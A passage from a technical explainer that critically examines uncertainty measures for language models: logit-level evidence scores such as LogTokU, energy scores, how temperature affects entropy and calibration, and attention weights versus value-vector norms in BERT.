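AU also changes, from 0.679 to 0.684. It is close to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens, because the formula treats 20 and 18 as counts of almost equal size. Softmax makes the first token 7.4 times as likely as the second, so the entropy of the actual prediction is only 0.365 nats.

Since each logit is a log-probability plus the log normaliser, zₖ = log pₖ + log Z, we can separate what EU takes from the probabilities from what it takes from the offset:

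EU = 1 / (1 + log Z + m), where m = (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ.

The number m is the average log-probability of the K most likely tokens, so no shift can change it. Any information LogTokU uses beyond the probabilities must come from log Z. A shift of the output head can therefore rank thousands of prompts by EU in any order.

Part of LogTokU's behaviour can be explained without the offset. Suppose K = 3 and log Z = 20. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, EU is 0.056. If each has a probability of one third, m is higher and EU falls to 0.050. Several strong candidates therefore lower EU even when log Z is the same. The lower EU can look like evidence that a model "knows more than one answer", but here it only reflects a flatter distribution. EU cannot distinguish three good answers from three bad guesses with the same probabilities unless log Z differs between them.

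The president example also shows less than it seems to, because softmax does not remove the information that several answers are correct. The top answer has a probability of 0.377 and other presidents share the rest. Their names are in the full list of probabilities, so someone who knows which names are correct can add up their probabilities. That information disappears when one reduces the distribution to its largest value or its entropy.

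### LogTokU in experiments

In their first experiment, Ma and colleagues used EU to decide when a model should give a second answer. The task used SemEval tweets, which can express several emotions at once. The model named its most likely emotion and added the second most likely if EU was low. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose the point earned by the first. On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, this rule had a normalised score of 86.2 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for always giving one label and 74.9 per cent for a rule that used entropy. It beat the best alternative on all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. However, the alternatives are hard to interpret because, as Ma and colleagues describe them, the rule that used the top probability added a label when the distribution was peaked, while the entropy rule added one when it was flat.

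The second experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. The models answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token. Ma and colleagues scored each token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and averaged the scores of the least reliable tokens to score the whole answer. They counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, gave it more than 0.5. They computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and is 50 per cent when the score is uninformative.

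On LLaMA2-7B, LogTokU reached 71.8 per cent, against 64.3 for entropy and 61.4 for the probability of the chosen token. Its lead over entropy on the six models ranged from 2.4 to 7.5 points. When another language model, rather than BLEURT, judged the answers, the lead shrank to 3.7 points on LLaMA2-7B and 0.4 on LLaMA2-70B. On LLaMA2-13B, the lead was 7.3 points when the score averaged the 25 least reliable tokens, but only 0.3 when it averaged all tokens.

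The scores do differ in how well they predict errors, but this does not show that log Z is responsible. m could have improved the SemEval rule's results, and the TruthfulQA score also includes AU. One could settle the matter by adding m to the rival scores, or by shifting the output head and repeating the whole experiment. Ma and colleagues report neither test.

### Does training fix the level of the logits?

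Ma and colleagues argue that training limits the size of the logits. To show this, they split the cross-entropy loss for the correct token y into an evidential loss and a remainder R, which they call a constraint on the logits:

−log p_y = −log((z_y + 1) / Σⱼ (zⱼ + 1)) + R

They obtain this split by adding terms and subtracting them again, so the two parts still sum to −log p_y, which does not depend on the offset. If the first token in their pair is correct, the loss is 0.127 for both [20, 18] and [30, 28]. The evidential part rises from 0.644 to 0.660, and R, the supposed constraint, falls from −0.517 to −0.533. R therefore rewards the larger logits here by exactly as much as the evidential part penalises them, so the loss as a whole does not favour raising or lowering both logits together.

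Ma and colleagues add a proof that evidence accumulates during training. They treat the logits as numbers that gradient descent adjusts directly. The gradients are the differences p − y from the previous section, which sum to zero over the vocabulary. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the first is correct, a step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. The total stays the same, but the sum of the top two rises by 0.090, which is the accumulation they prove. It requires the correct token to be among the top K. If the third token is correct, the sum of the top two falls by 0.910.

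This result undermines the motive for LogTokU. If every step preserves the sum of the logits, anyone who knows the initial sum can recover all the logits from the probabilities, so softmax would discard nothing about the strength of the evidence. The logits also would not keep growing in the example with 3,000 encounters. Once the model gives a, b and c one third each, an example with the answer a raises the logit of a by two thirds of a step and lowers the other two by one third of a step each. These changes cancel after one example of each answer, so the remaining examples would leave the logits unchanged on average.

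Ma and colleagues are right that training affects the level of the logits, because real training changes weights that many contexts share, and under Adam the average logit drifts. But they don't connect this drift with how often a particular question appeared in training.

They also concede that LogTokU fails on distilled models, because models trained to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities lose the strength of evidence in their logits. The same reasoning applies to ordinary training, which also compares only the model's probabilities with a target. In ordinary training, the target is the actual next token instead of a larger model's distribution.

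### Learning the concentration from labelled examples

Chun and colleagues prove that cross-entropy does not identify the Dirichlet concentration α₀. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the training examples are separable, meaning that a classifier could get all of them right, and that the model has unlimited capacity, so that it can produce any logits. The parameters are α = f(z) + b, where f is an increasing function that is never negative and b is a constant, usually 1. For C classes and a growing number t, they construct two sets of logits:

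- 0 for the correct class and −t for every other class
- t for the correct class and 0 for every other class

Both constructions have the loss log(1 + (C − 1)e⁻ᵗ), which approaches zero as t grows, but α₀ stays bounded in the first and grows without limit in the second. For example, with three classes, b = 1 and the softplus function f(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the loss at t = 10 is about 0.00009 in both cases, while α₀ is 3.7 in the first and 14.4 in the second. At t = 100, α₀ is still 3.7 in the first but 104.4 in the second.

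The second construction adds t to every logit in the first, so both give the same probabilities and the same loss. The assumptions are needed only to bring the loss down to zero. In ordinary text, one context can have several continuations, so the examples are not separable and the loss cannot reach zero. Adding the same constant to every logit still changes α₀ in that case without changing the loss.

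Their remedy, the Evidential Transformation Network (ETN), is a small network that learns from labelled examples how to transform the logits. For each input, it takes the model's last hidden state and predicts a distribution over a positive factor A. The method multiplies all the logits by A, converts the results into Dirichlet parameters, and averages the predictions over several sampled values of A. The original model's weights do not change. ETN is trained with an evidential loss, so here the labels and the chosen ν determine what a given concentration means.

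Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE and OBQA. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to score how well each measure separated correct answers from wrong ones. A random score would get about 90 on RACE and 89 on OBQA. The transformed concentration α₀ reached 96.0 and 94.6, while the ordinary model's highest probability reached 97.1 and 96.9. Results were mixed for telling these questions apart from unfamiliar ones in other subjects. The spread of the Dirichlet distribution scored 94.7 and 90.9, and the ordinary highest probability scored 96.0 and 89.8. ETN did much better than most other ways of making a trained model evidential, but these results give little reason to prefer α₀ to a plain probability for spotting wrong answers.

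*UT-ACA* (2026) reports a similar contrast for single tokens. It trained evidential classifiers on the logits and hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect tokens where the model was wrong or lacked the answer. The average probability that the classifiers' Dirichlet distribution assigned to "uncertain" gave a mean accuracy of 70.9 per cent. Uncertainty computed from the distribution's total mass gave 58.3 per cent, hardly more than the 55.5 per cent for the gap between the two largest logits.

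ETN also still depends on the offset, because multiplying logits by a positive number cannot change their sign. If a shift makes all four answer logits negative, softplus gives each a value below 0.69, whatever the multiplier A is. The total evidence from the logits then stays below 2.8, however sure the model is. Anyone who shifts the output head has to refit ETN, which may then work less well. Chun and colleagues describe the benefits of their method as largely empirical and mention recent work arguing that evidential training does not guarantee a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

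### A frozen model

A company that deploys one model can reply that nobody will shift the model's output head. The weights are fixed, so the logits are as reproducible as the probabilities. If log Z tends to be lower on questions the model gets wrong, the company can use a low value as a warning, even if no one can explain the pattern.

This is a good reply, and the LogTokU results may include such cases. But the method helps more in some tests than in others. Cui and colleagues compared it with entropy on two models and three question sets, using 800 questions from each. BioASQ covers biomedicine and TriviaQA covers general knowledge. The AUROC values, in per cent, were as follows.

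| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | BioASQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | Entropy | 67.3 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | LogTokU | 72.2 | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Entropy | 65.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | LogTokU | 66.0 | 64.5 | 75.2 |

The reported margins of error run from about 2 to 5 points, and only the 8.6-point lead on TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B clearly exceeds them. On the same model, LogTokU had no advantage on the other two sets. A developer who wants to use logit levels should therefore fit the threshold on labelled answers from the intended task, and refit it for every new checkpoint (saved version of the weights). The fit should include the log-probabilities. If adding log Z then improves the predictions, it is a useful signal for that checkpoint.

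A correlation between logits and accuracy within one checkpoint supports a statement like "this model's answers were wrong more often when its logits were below this level." It does not support the claim that the subject appeared often in the training data, or that the model has more knowledge than another model with lower logits. The first claim requires evidence about the training data, and the second requires evidence about both models' answers.

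### Reading GPT-4's evidence from a smaller model

Many commercial models do not return logits. Cui and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LogTokU, try to get around this by training a small open model, the proxy, to imitate the commercial model, the target. They collect about 1,000 of the target's answers to 100 prompts and train the proxy to predict these texts. They also train a discriminator to tell the proxy's answers from the target's, and train the proxy to produce answers that the discriminator mistakes for the target's. To assess a new answer from the target, they feed it to the proxy and apply the LogTokU formulas to the proxy's logits.

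A proxy trained on a target model's answers cannot pick up the offset in the target's logits. Suppose two copies of GPT-4 are identical except that one adds 10 to every logit. Any given text is equally likely to come from either copy, so training on either one's answers would lead to the same range of proxies. The level of the proxy's logits must come from its own earlier training and from how the imitation changes its weights.

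The results fit this explanation. On GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, the method reached an AUROC of 0.808 with a trained LLaMA3-3B as the proxy, and 0.778 with the same model before it was trained on any of GPT-4's answers. On answers from LLaMA2-70B, whose logits are available, the trained proxy scored 80.2 per cent, while LLaMA2-70B's own logits scored 72.2. Cui and colleagues suggest that small models are less overconfident than large ones. They may be right, and a second model can be a useful check on the first. But the score measures the small model's predictions as it processes GPT-4's answer, not GPT-4's knowledge.

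A student model can learn epistemic uncertainty if the teacher supplies more than samples of text. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, use teachers that make several predictions for each input, either with different prompts or with different samples of their weights. Suppose all of a teacher's predictions for one text are 50 per cent "positive", while for another text half are 90 per cent and half are 10 per cent. Both sets average 50 per cent, but the predictions conflict only on the second text.

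A student with a softmax output can learn only the average of the teacher's predictions. Nemani and colleagues also train a student with a Dirichlet output to give high probability density to all of the teacher's predictions. This favours a large α₀ where the predictions agree and a small one where they conflict. An optional penalty pulls α₀ toward a learned average to stop it from growing too large. Adding the same constant to all of the student's logits would worsen its fit to the teacher, so the offset is meaningful in this model. But it measures disagreement among a particular teacher's predictions, which may not track the number of relevant training examples.

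### Energy scores for unfamiliar inputs

The same offset appears in energy scores, which are supposed to detect inputs unlike those a model met in training. The energy of an input is the negative log normaliser:

E = −log Z

A high energy (a low log Z) serves as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues proposed this score for image classifiers in 2020. Later work applied it to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a related method for language models, Semantic Energy, which uses the logits of several sampled answers.

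In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a constant to all logits lowers the energy by that constant but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For logits [20, 18] the energy is −20.13, and for [30, 28] it is −30.13. They count this as an advantage because an unfamiliar input might lower all the logits by the same amount, which would raise the energy but leave the entropy unchanged.

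That can happen in a particular trained network, but the cross-entropy loss does not enforce it. The prompts P and Q from the previous section show how easily the ranking changes. P has the logits 2, 1 and 0 and an energy of −2.41, and Q has the logits 3, 3 and 3 and an energy of −4.10, so P seems less familiar. Shifting the output head so that Q's logits become 0, 0 and 0 raises Q's energy to −1.10, and Q then seems less familiar than P. The two methods are directly related, since LogTokU's formula can be written in terms of the energy as EU = 1 / (1 − E + m). In a model that reached the minimum of z-loss on every input, the energy would be zero everywhere and could not detect anything.

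Changing the training can make the level of the logits matter, as with evidential learning. For their tests with unfamiliar nodes, Xu and colleagues add an energy-margin penalty from an earlier method, GNNSafe++. Such penalties push the energy of familiar inputs below one threshold and the energy of unfamiliar examples above another. Adding the same constant to all the logits can then move inputs across a threshold and increase the loss, so training now constrains the offset. But Xu and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each dataset, so the same energy can count as familiar in one of their models and unfamiliar in another.

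## Entropy read as confidence, and the choice of temperature

Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the entropy, which is an advantage over the scores in the previous section, but multiplying them by a constant does. At T = 1, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats, although the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

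### What rescaling preserves

The probabilities depend on the logits and the temperature only through z/T. Multiplying both by the same positive number s leaves the probabilities unchanged, because (s zᵢ)/(s T) = zᵢ/T. For example, the logits 4, 2 and 0 at T = 2 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1. If an engineer doubled every parameter in a model's output head and users doubled the temperature, they would get the same text distribution.

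The phrase "temperature invariance" can refer to several different facts, which the following table separates. It assumes that the logits are not all equal.

| Change | Order of tokens | Probabilities, entropy | Logit differences | Ratios of logit differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add c to every logit | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply logits and T by s | same | same | change | same |
| Multiply only the logits by s | same | change | change | same |
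| Multiply only T by s | same | change | same | same |

If neither the offset nor the scale of the logits is known, what remains is the order of the tokens and the ratios

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (zₖ − zₗ) = log(pᵢ/pⱼ) / log(pₖ/pₗ).

Ratios of logit differences stay the same when the logits are shifted and rescaled, just as the ratio of two temperature rises is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other quantity that stays the same is determined by these ratios. This is because we can shift and rescale a list of logits so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Every other entry is then a ratio of logit differences, and two lists that give the same result differ only by a shift and a positive scale. If the scale is the same for all prompts, ratios of differences from separate prompts also stay the same.

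The ratios between logits cannot measure confidence. The logits 2, 1 and 0 have the same ratios as 0.02, 0.01 and 0, but at T = 1 the first set gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while the second gives 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Any statement about how sure a model is must therefore specify the temperature.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove a converse to the claim that rescaling preserves the top token. Suppose an adjustment replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, and never changes which token or tokens have the highest logit. Then it must multiply all logits by one positive number and add the same amount to each. The constraint on b follows from the case where all logits are 0, since the tokens must stay tied and b must therefore have the same entry for every token. Softmax ignores the common amount, so the only adjustment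 of this form that preserves every top choice is a change of temperature.

One can change the temperature without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, the square roots of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Anyone with the full list of probabilities at a known temperature can therefore compute the entropy at any other temperature.

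### A comparison that temperature reverses

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 1,001 tokens receives two prompts. On prompt A, two tokens have a logit of 40 and the other 999 have 0. On prompt B, one token has a logit of 10 and the other 1,000 have 0.

| | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
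| Prompt B | 0.48 | 6.40 | 0.957 | 0.129 |

At T = 1 the model seems less sure on A, and at T = 2 it seems much less sure on B. The order reverses at about T = 1.045. The order by top probability, another common measure of confidence, also reverses between T = 1 and T = 2.

On A, the two leading tokens split the probability equally at any temperature, and the rest are so far behind that even at T = 2 they share only about a millionth of the total. On B, the 1,000 other tokens each have a probability of 0.00004 at T = 1, which adds up to 4 per cent. At T = 2 their combined probability rises to 87 per cent.

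A formula for the rate of change explains the contrast. Write β for 1/T and Z(β) for the sum of exp(βzᵢ). The entropy is H = log Z(β) − β E[z], where E[z] is the average logit weighted by the probabilities at that temperature. The derivative of log Z(β) is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is the variance of the logits under the same weights. Hence

dH/dβ = −β Var(z), or equivalently dH/dT = Var(z) / T³.

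At T = 1 the variance is about 4.2 for B and practically zero for A, so a small rise in temperature adds entropy to B and almost none to A. Even when two prompts have the same entropy at one temperature, changing the temperature can affect their entropies very differently.

Even at T = 1, whether the model is more confident on B than on A depends on the measure. Covering 99 per cent of the probability takes two tokens on A and 771 on B.

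Such reversals need at least three tokens. With two, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, divided by T, so a larger gap means lower entropy at every temperature. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", changing the temperature for all prompts together therefore changes their entropies but not their ranking.

### Single tokens and whole texts

The variance is never negative, so raising the temperature can never lower the entropy of a single next-token distribution. Mattei and Loureiro point to an older and stronger result, that a colder version of a distribution majorises every warmer version of it. One distribution majorises another if, for every k, its k most likely outcomes have at least as much total probability as the other's k most likely outcomes. For a single prompt, all the usual measures of spread therefore agree on which of two temperatures gives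 more uncertainty. The theorem does not cover comparisons between prompts. At T = 1, neither A nor B majorises the other, because B has the more likely top token but A has more probability on its top two.

Temperature also has a geometric interpretation. Suppose we want the distribution q that has a chosen entropy and is closest to the original p, as measured by the divergence KL(q‖p). If p has a single most likely outcome and no zero probabilities, q is p at some other temperature. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate this with a target entropy of 0.9 nats. The distribution (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) reaches it at T ≈ 2.7, where it becomes about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62). The much flatter (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) reaches it at T ≈ 0.25.

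Two very different predictions can thus have the same entropy if we choose the temperature separately for each. If a prediction has a single top token, adjusting the temperature can give it any entropy strictly between zero and log K, the maximum for K tokens. But prompt A's two best tokens stay tied at every temperature, so its entropy can't fall below log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy of a whole text, because software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Applying it to the probabilities of complete texts would require a sum over all possible texts. Mattei and Loureiro show the effect with a two-token model. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, which leads to the more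 uncertain second token. Going from T = 0.5 to T = 0.1 raises the entropy of the pair slightly, from about 1.05 to 1.08 nats.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose the first token has two possible values. One, with probability 0.6, is followed by any of 1,000 equally likely tokens, and the other, with probability 0.4, is always followed by the same token. At T = 1 the entropy of the pair is 4.82 nats. At T = 0.5, applied to each token, the probability of the first branch rises to 0.69, its 1,000 continuations remain equally likely, and the entropy rises to 5.40 nats. Applying T = 0.5 to complete pairs instead would reduce the entropy to 0.03 nats, because the fixed pair has a probability of 0.4 and each of the others only 0.0006. These are constructed cases, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real language models.

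### Whether T = 1 is special

One can object that T = 1 isn't an arbitrary choice, because the training loss uses the probabilities at T = 1. The objection has some force. Training can rescale the logits itself, by changing the size of the output head. If L is the average of −log p for the correct tokens, Mattei and Loureiro's formula for its derivative is

dL/dβ = (1/β) × (average of −log p for the correct tokens − average entropy).

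If no rescaling of the trained model's logits would lower the loss, this derivative is zero at T = 1, and the average entropy equals the average loss. For example, a model with an average loss of 2 nats per token on its training text would also have an average entropy of 2 nats per token on that text. Its entropy would therefore predict its loss correctly on average.

This gives T = 1 a meaning for a particular set of weights and a particular body of text. The entropy can still be wrong for individual prompts, since overconfidence on one subject can offset underconfidence on another. The meaning also may not hold for new text, or after developers train the model further for another goal.

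Developers further train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO) to give answers that people prefer. Neither method aims to predict the next token of ordinary text. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are correct. Mattei and Loureiro, citing the 2025 study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by Nakkiran and colleagues, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both for next tokens and for the meaning of their answers, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration.

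Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, agree that alignment with preferences often makes models overconfident. But the four models they tested had already been aligned, so their results can't be used to tell how much of the error existed before alignment. They then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions, with an added reward for high entropy, and compared calibration error before and after this stage. To compute the error, they sorted answers into bins by the model's highest probability and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers. On a version of Llama-3.1, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 74.2 per cent, but calibration error also rose, from 17.8 to 21.3 percentage points. The error rose on two of the other three models as well.

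T = 1 is therefore a reasonable default for a pretrained model on text like its training data. For a chat model, we can no longer use the training loss to determine which temperature makes the probabilities, or the entropy, match the model's errors.

### Fitting a temperature to labelled answers

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which takes a set of questions with known answers and chooses the temperature that minimises the average −log p of the correct ones. This temperature is easy to find, and there is a single best value whenever the model gets at least one question wrong. If the model gets every question right, the best temperature is zero, which may only reflect luck if the set is small. At a fitted temperature, the average entropy again equals the average loss, this time on the labelled questions. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy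 stays the same.

The result depends heavily on the questions used to fit the temperature. Jin and colleagues fitted one temperature for each model on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and another on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | No change | Temperature fitted on Alpaca | Temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions |
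|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

For Llama-3.1 and Vicuna, the Alpaca temperature was worse than none. For OLMo 2, it worked almost as well as the matched one, so a temperature can sometimes transfer. Some of the difference may come from format rather than subject matter, because Alpaca has free-form responses while the test asks for one of a few letters.

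Jin and colleagues recommend changing the model during training instead. Their method adjusts the scale and offset of each token's logit separately while it fine-tunes the model. When trained on Alpaca, it had a lower error than the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models. When both used multiple-choice questions, the single temperature did better on all four. By Mattei and Loureiro's theorem, adjusting each token separately can also change the top answer. Llama-3.1's accuracy fell from 66.8 to 64.5 per cent with the version trained on Alpaca.

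### Temperature and the entropy of meanings

For free-form answers, the entropy of single tokens mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are different strings but the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. The result still depends on the sampling temperature, which earlier work fixed at 0.5 or 1.0.

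Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared these settings with a fitted temperature. They used three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets, drew ten answers per question, and fitted a separate temperature for each model and question set on about 60,000 examples. They then measured how well semantic entropy separated correct from wrong answers on 2,000 other questions. In one version of the test, the answer judged comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so changing the temperature affects the entropy but not the answer. The AUROC values below, in per cent, are for Qwen-2.5-7B in this version, with the entropy based on the number of answers in each group.

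| Question set | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75.5 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions | 69.0 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| SQuAD | 59.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 |

For the same model and the same answers, the temperature determines whether entropy is barely or fairly informative about errors. The fitted temperature did not always score highest. On Natural Questions, when the entropy also took each answer's likelihood into account, it scored 73.7, compared with 74.5 for T = 0.5.

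Temperature changed calibration even more than the ranking. On Natural Questions, the average gap between Qwen's confidence in a meaning and its accuracy was 48.7 points at T = 1.0, 31.9 at T = 0.5 and 15.5 at the fitted temperature. On SQuAD, where the model can read the answer in a passage, the gap was already about 5 points, and the fitted temperature made it slightly larger.

On Natural Questions, the gap shrank when the temperature was lowered to 0.5, which is puzzling. Qwen answered only about a third of these questions correctly, so a gap of 48.7 points must come mainly from overconfidence. Lowering the temperature should make the sampled answers agree more, which would increase confidence further and widen the gap. Multiplying the logits by 0.5, equivalent to a temperature of 2, would produce the observed pattern, but the formula that Lamb and colleagues give divides by the temperature.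 The results are good evidence that the scale of the logits matters, but weaker evidence about which temperatures to prefer.

### Entropy along a sampled text

Temperature can affect the entropy of a longer text in two ways. It influences which tokens the model writes, and it may also enter the formula for the entropy at each step. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, separated these effects by always computing the entropy at T = 1. They had Qwen3-4B solve the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They sampled 1,024 solutions per problem at each temperature above 0 and averaged the entropy over the tokens of a solution.

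The average entropy still rose with the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and after an unlikely token the model's next prediction is often more spread out. But the average share of correct solutions was nearly the same at all temperatures, so the higher entropy did not mean that the model had become worse at the problems.

The relation between entropy and correctness also changed with temperature. On easy and medium problems, correct solutions had higher entropy than incorrect ones at low sampling temperatures and lower entropy at high ones. A filter that discards high-entropy solutions would therefore help at high temperatures and do harm at low ones. On one hard problem, the correct solutions did not consistently have lower entropy, but only 2 of 1,024 solutions were correct, too few to establish a pattern. Wu and colleagues also tried to use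 entropy to recognise easy problems and stop sampling early, but its distribution differed too much between datasets for a general rule.

### How to report entropy

Anyone reporting an entropy value should state the temperature used to compute it. If the model generated the text, they should also state the sampling temperature and any rule that excluded unlikely tokens. The two temperatures can differ, as in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. Specifying that T divides the logits also helps, because some authors, including Mattei and Loureiro, use the inverse temperature β, and a β of 0.5 is a T of 2.

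Entropy depends as much on the set of tokens included. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the entropy on prompt B at T = 1 from 0.48 nats to 0.02. The error grows with temperature, because the missing tokens have most of their influence at higher temperatures. Vocabulary size also affects comparisons between models, since a uniform distribution has an entropy of 10.8 nats over 50,000 tokens and 12.4 over 250,000. For longer texts, a report should specify whether the figure is an average per token, the entropy over complete texts or the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning.

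To support a claim that a model is less sure on one prompt than on another, one can compute both entropies over a range of temperatures and state at which temperatures the first prompt has the higher entropy. For the two prompts above, one could write: "At T = 1, over all 1,001 tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats on A and 0.48 on B; above T = 1.045, B has the higher entropy." If the claim is about how often the model will be wrong, the temperature should be fitted on labelled questions of the same kind and format, and the report should include the fitted value and the calibration error on questions not used in the fit.

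## Attention weights and value norms in BERT

An attention weight is incomplete without the value vector it multiplies, but many early studies of attention looked only at the weights. They often studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in masked words, so its positions can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT put very large attention weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage and has no content of its own. Yet changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, which is hard to explain if attention weights show what a model focuses on.

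Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for the answer in the value vectors. A head averages its value vectors with the attention weights and then applies the output matrix W_O. Since matrix multiplication distributes over sums, applying W_O to each value vector first gives the same result:

(Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ) W_O = Σₛ aₜₛ fₛ, where fₛ = vₛ W_O = (xₛ W_V + b_V) W_O

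Here b_V is a learned bias that BERT adds to every value vector of the head, and fₛ is the projected value vector. Position s adds the vector aₜₛ fₛ to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the position's contribution by this vector's length, or norm, aₜₛ ‖fₛ‖. Vectors can cancel, so these lengths are not shares of the output. For example, if two positions add (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each vector has length 3, but they sum to zero.

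The lengths of value vectors can reverse a ranking by attention weight. In an example adapted from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2.0, while a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 adds only 0.9. Bricken and Pehlevan also plotted 500,000 randomly chosen pairs of weight and value vector from each of two versions of GPT-2, with 117 million and 774 million parameters, and found that vectors with little weight can be much longer than the rest.

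### The separator's short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, with an average length of 122 tokens. Each sequence had two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator after each paragraph. The model had 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144 heads to compare.

The lengths of the projected value vectors varied considerably within a head, with a standard deviation that averaged 22 per cent of the mean. In one head of the second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The inputs to the heads varied less in length, with a standard deviation of about 12 per cent of the mean. Most of the variation came from the value and output matrices. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, these matrices stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

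Judged by weight, the separator, the classification token, periods and commas stood out, as Clark and colleagues had found. Judged by weighted length, these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the separator tended to have a short vector where it had a large weight. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. (An appendix describes these figures as correlations with the weighted length. The caption and the main text both refer to the unweighted length, which also fits a map of the separator's weights and lengths in all heads.)

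This supports Clark and colleagues' proposal that a large weight on the separator means the head is inactive. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. If the text doesn't contain what the head responds to, the head can still add very little by putting its weight on a token with a short projected value vector.

Common words also had shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how often they occur in BERT's training data, with the most common word first. This rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore seems to discount common words mainly through vector length, although among ordinary words the attention weights also favour rare ones a little.

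### A check against human word alignments

These results show that weights and lengths differ, but not which better reflects what a head uses. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English, a task where people can mark which source word corresponds to which translated word. They fed the models sentence pairs with known alignments. After combining the heads of a layer, they picked for each English word the German word with the largest weight or the largest weighted length.

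At each step, the model receives the English word it has just written and predicts the next one. In one example, it has received "a" and is about to write "student". Its early layers attend to "ein", the German for "a", while its later layers attend to "Schüler", the German for "student". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored alignments with the input word and with the output word separately. The table gives their alignment error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs, where zero means perfect agreement with the human alignments.

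| Alignment with | Layer | 4 heads, weight | 4 heads, length | 8 heads, weight | 8 heads, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word | average | 68.4 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 63.2 |
| Output word | best | 47.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
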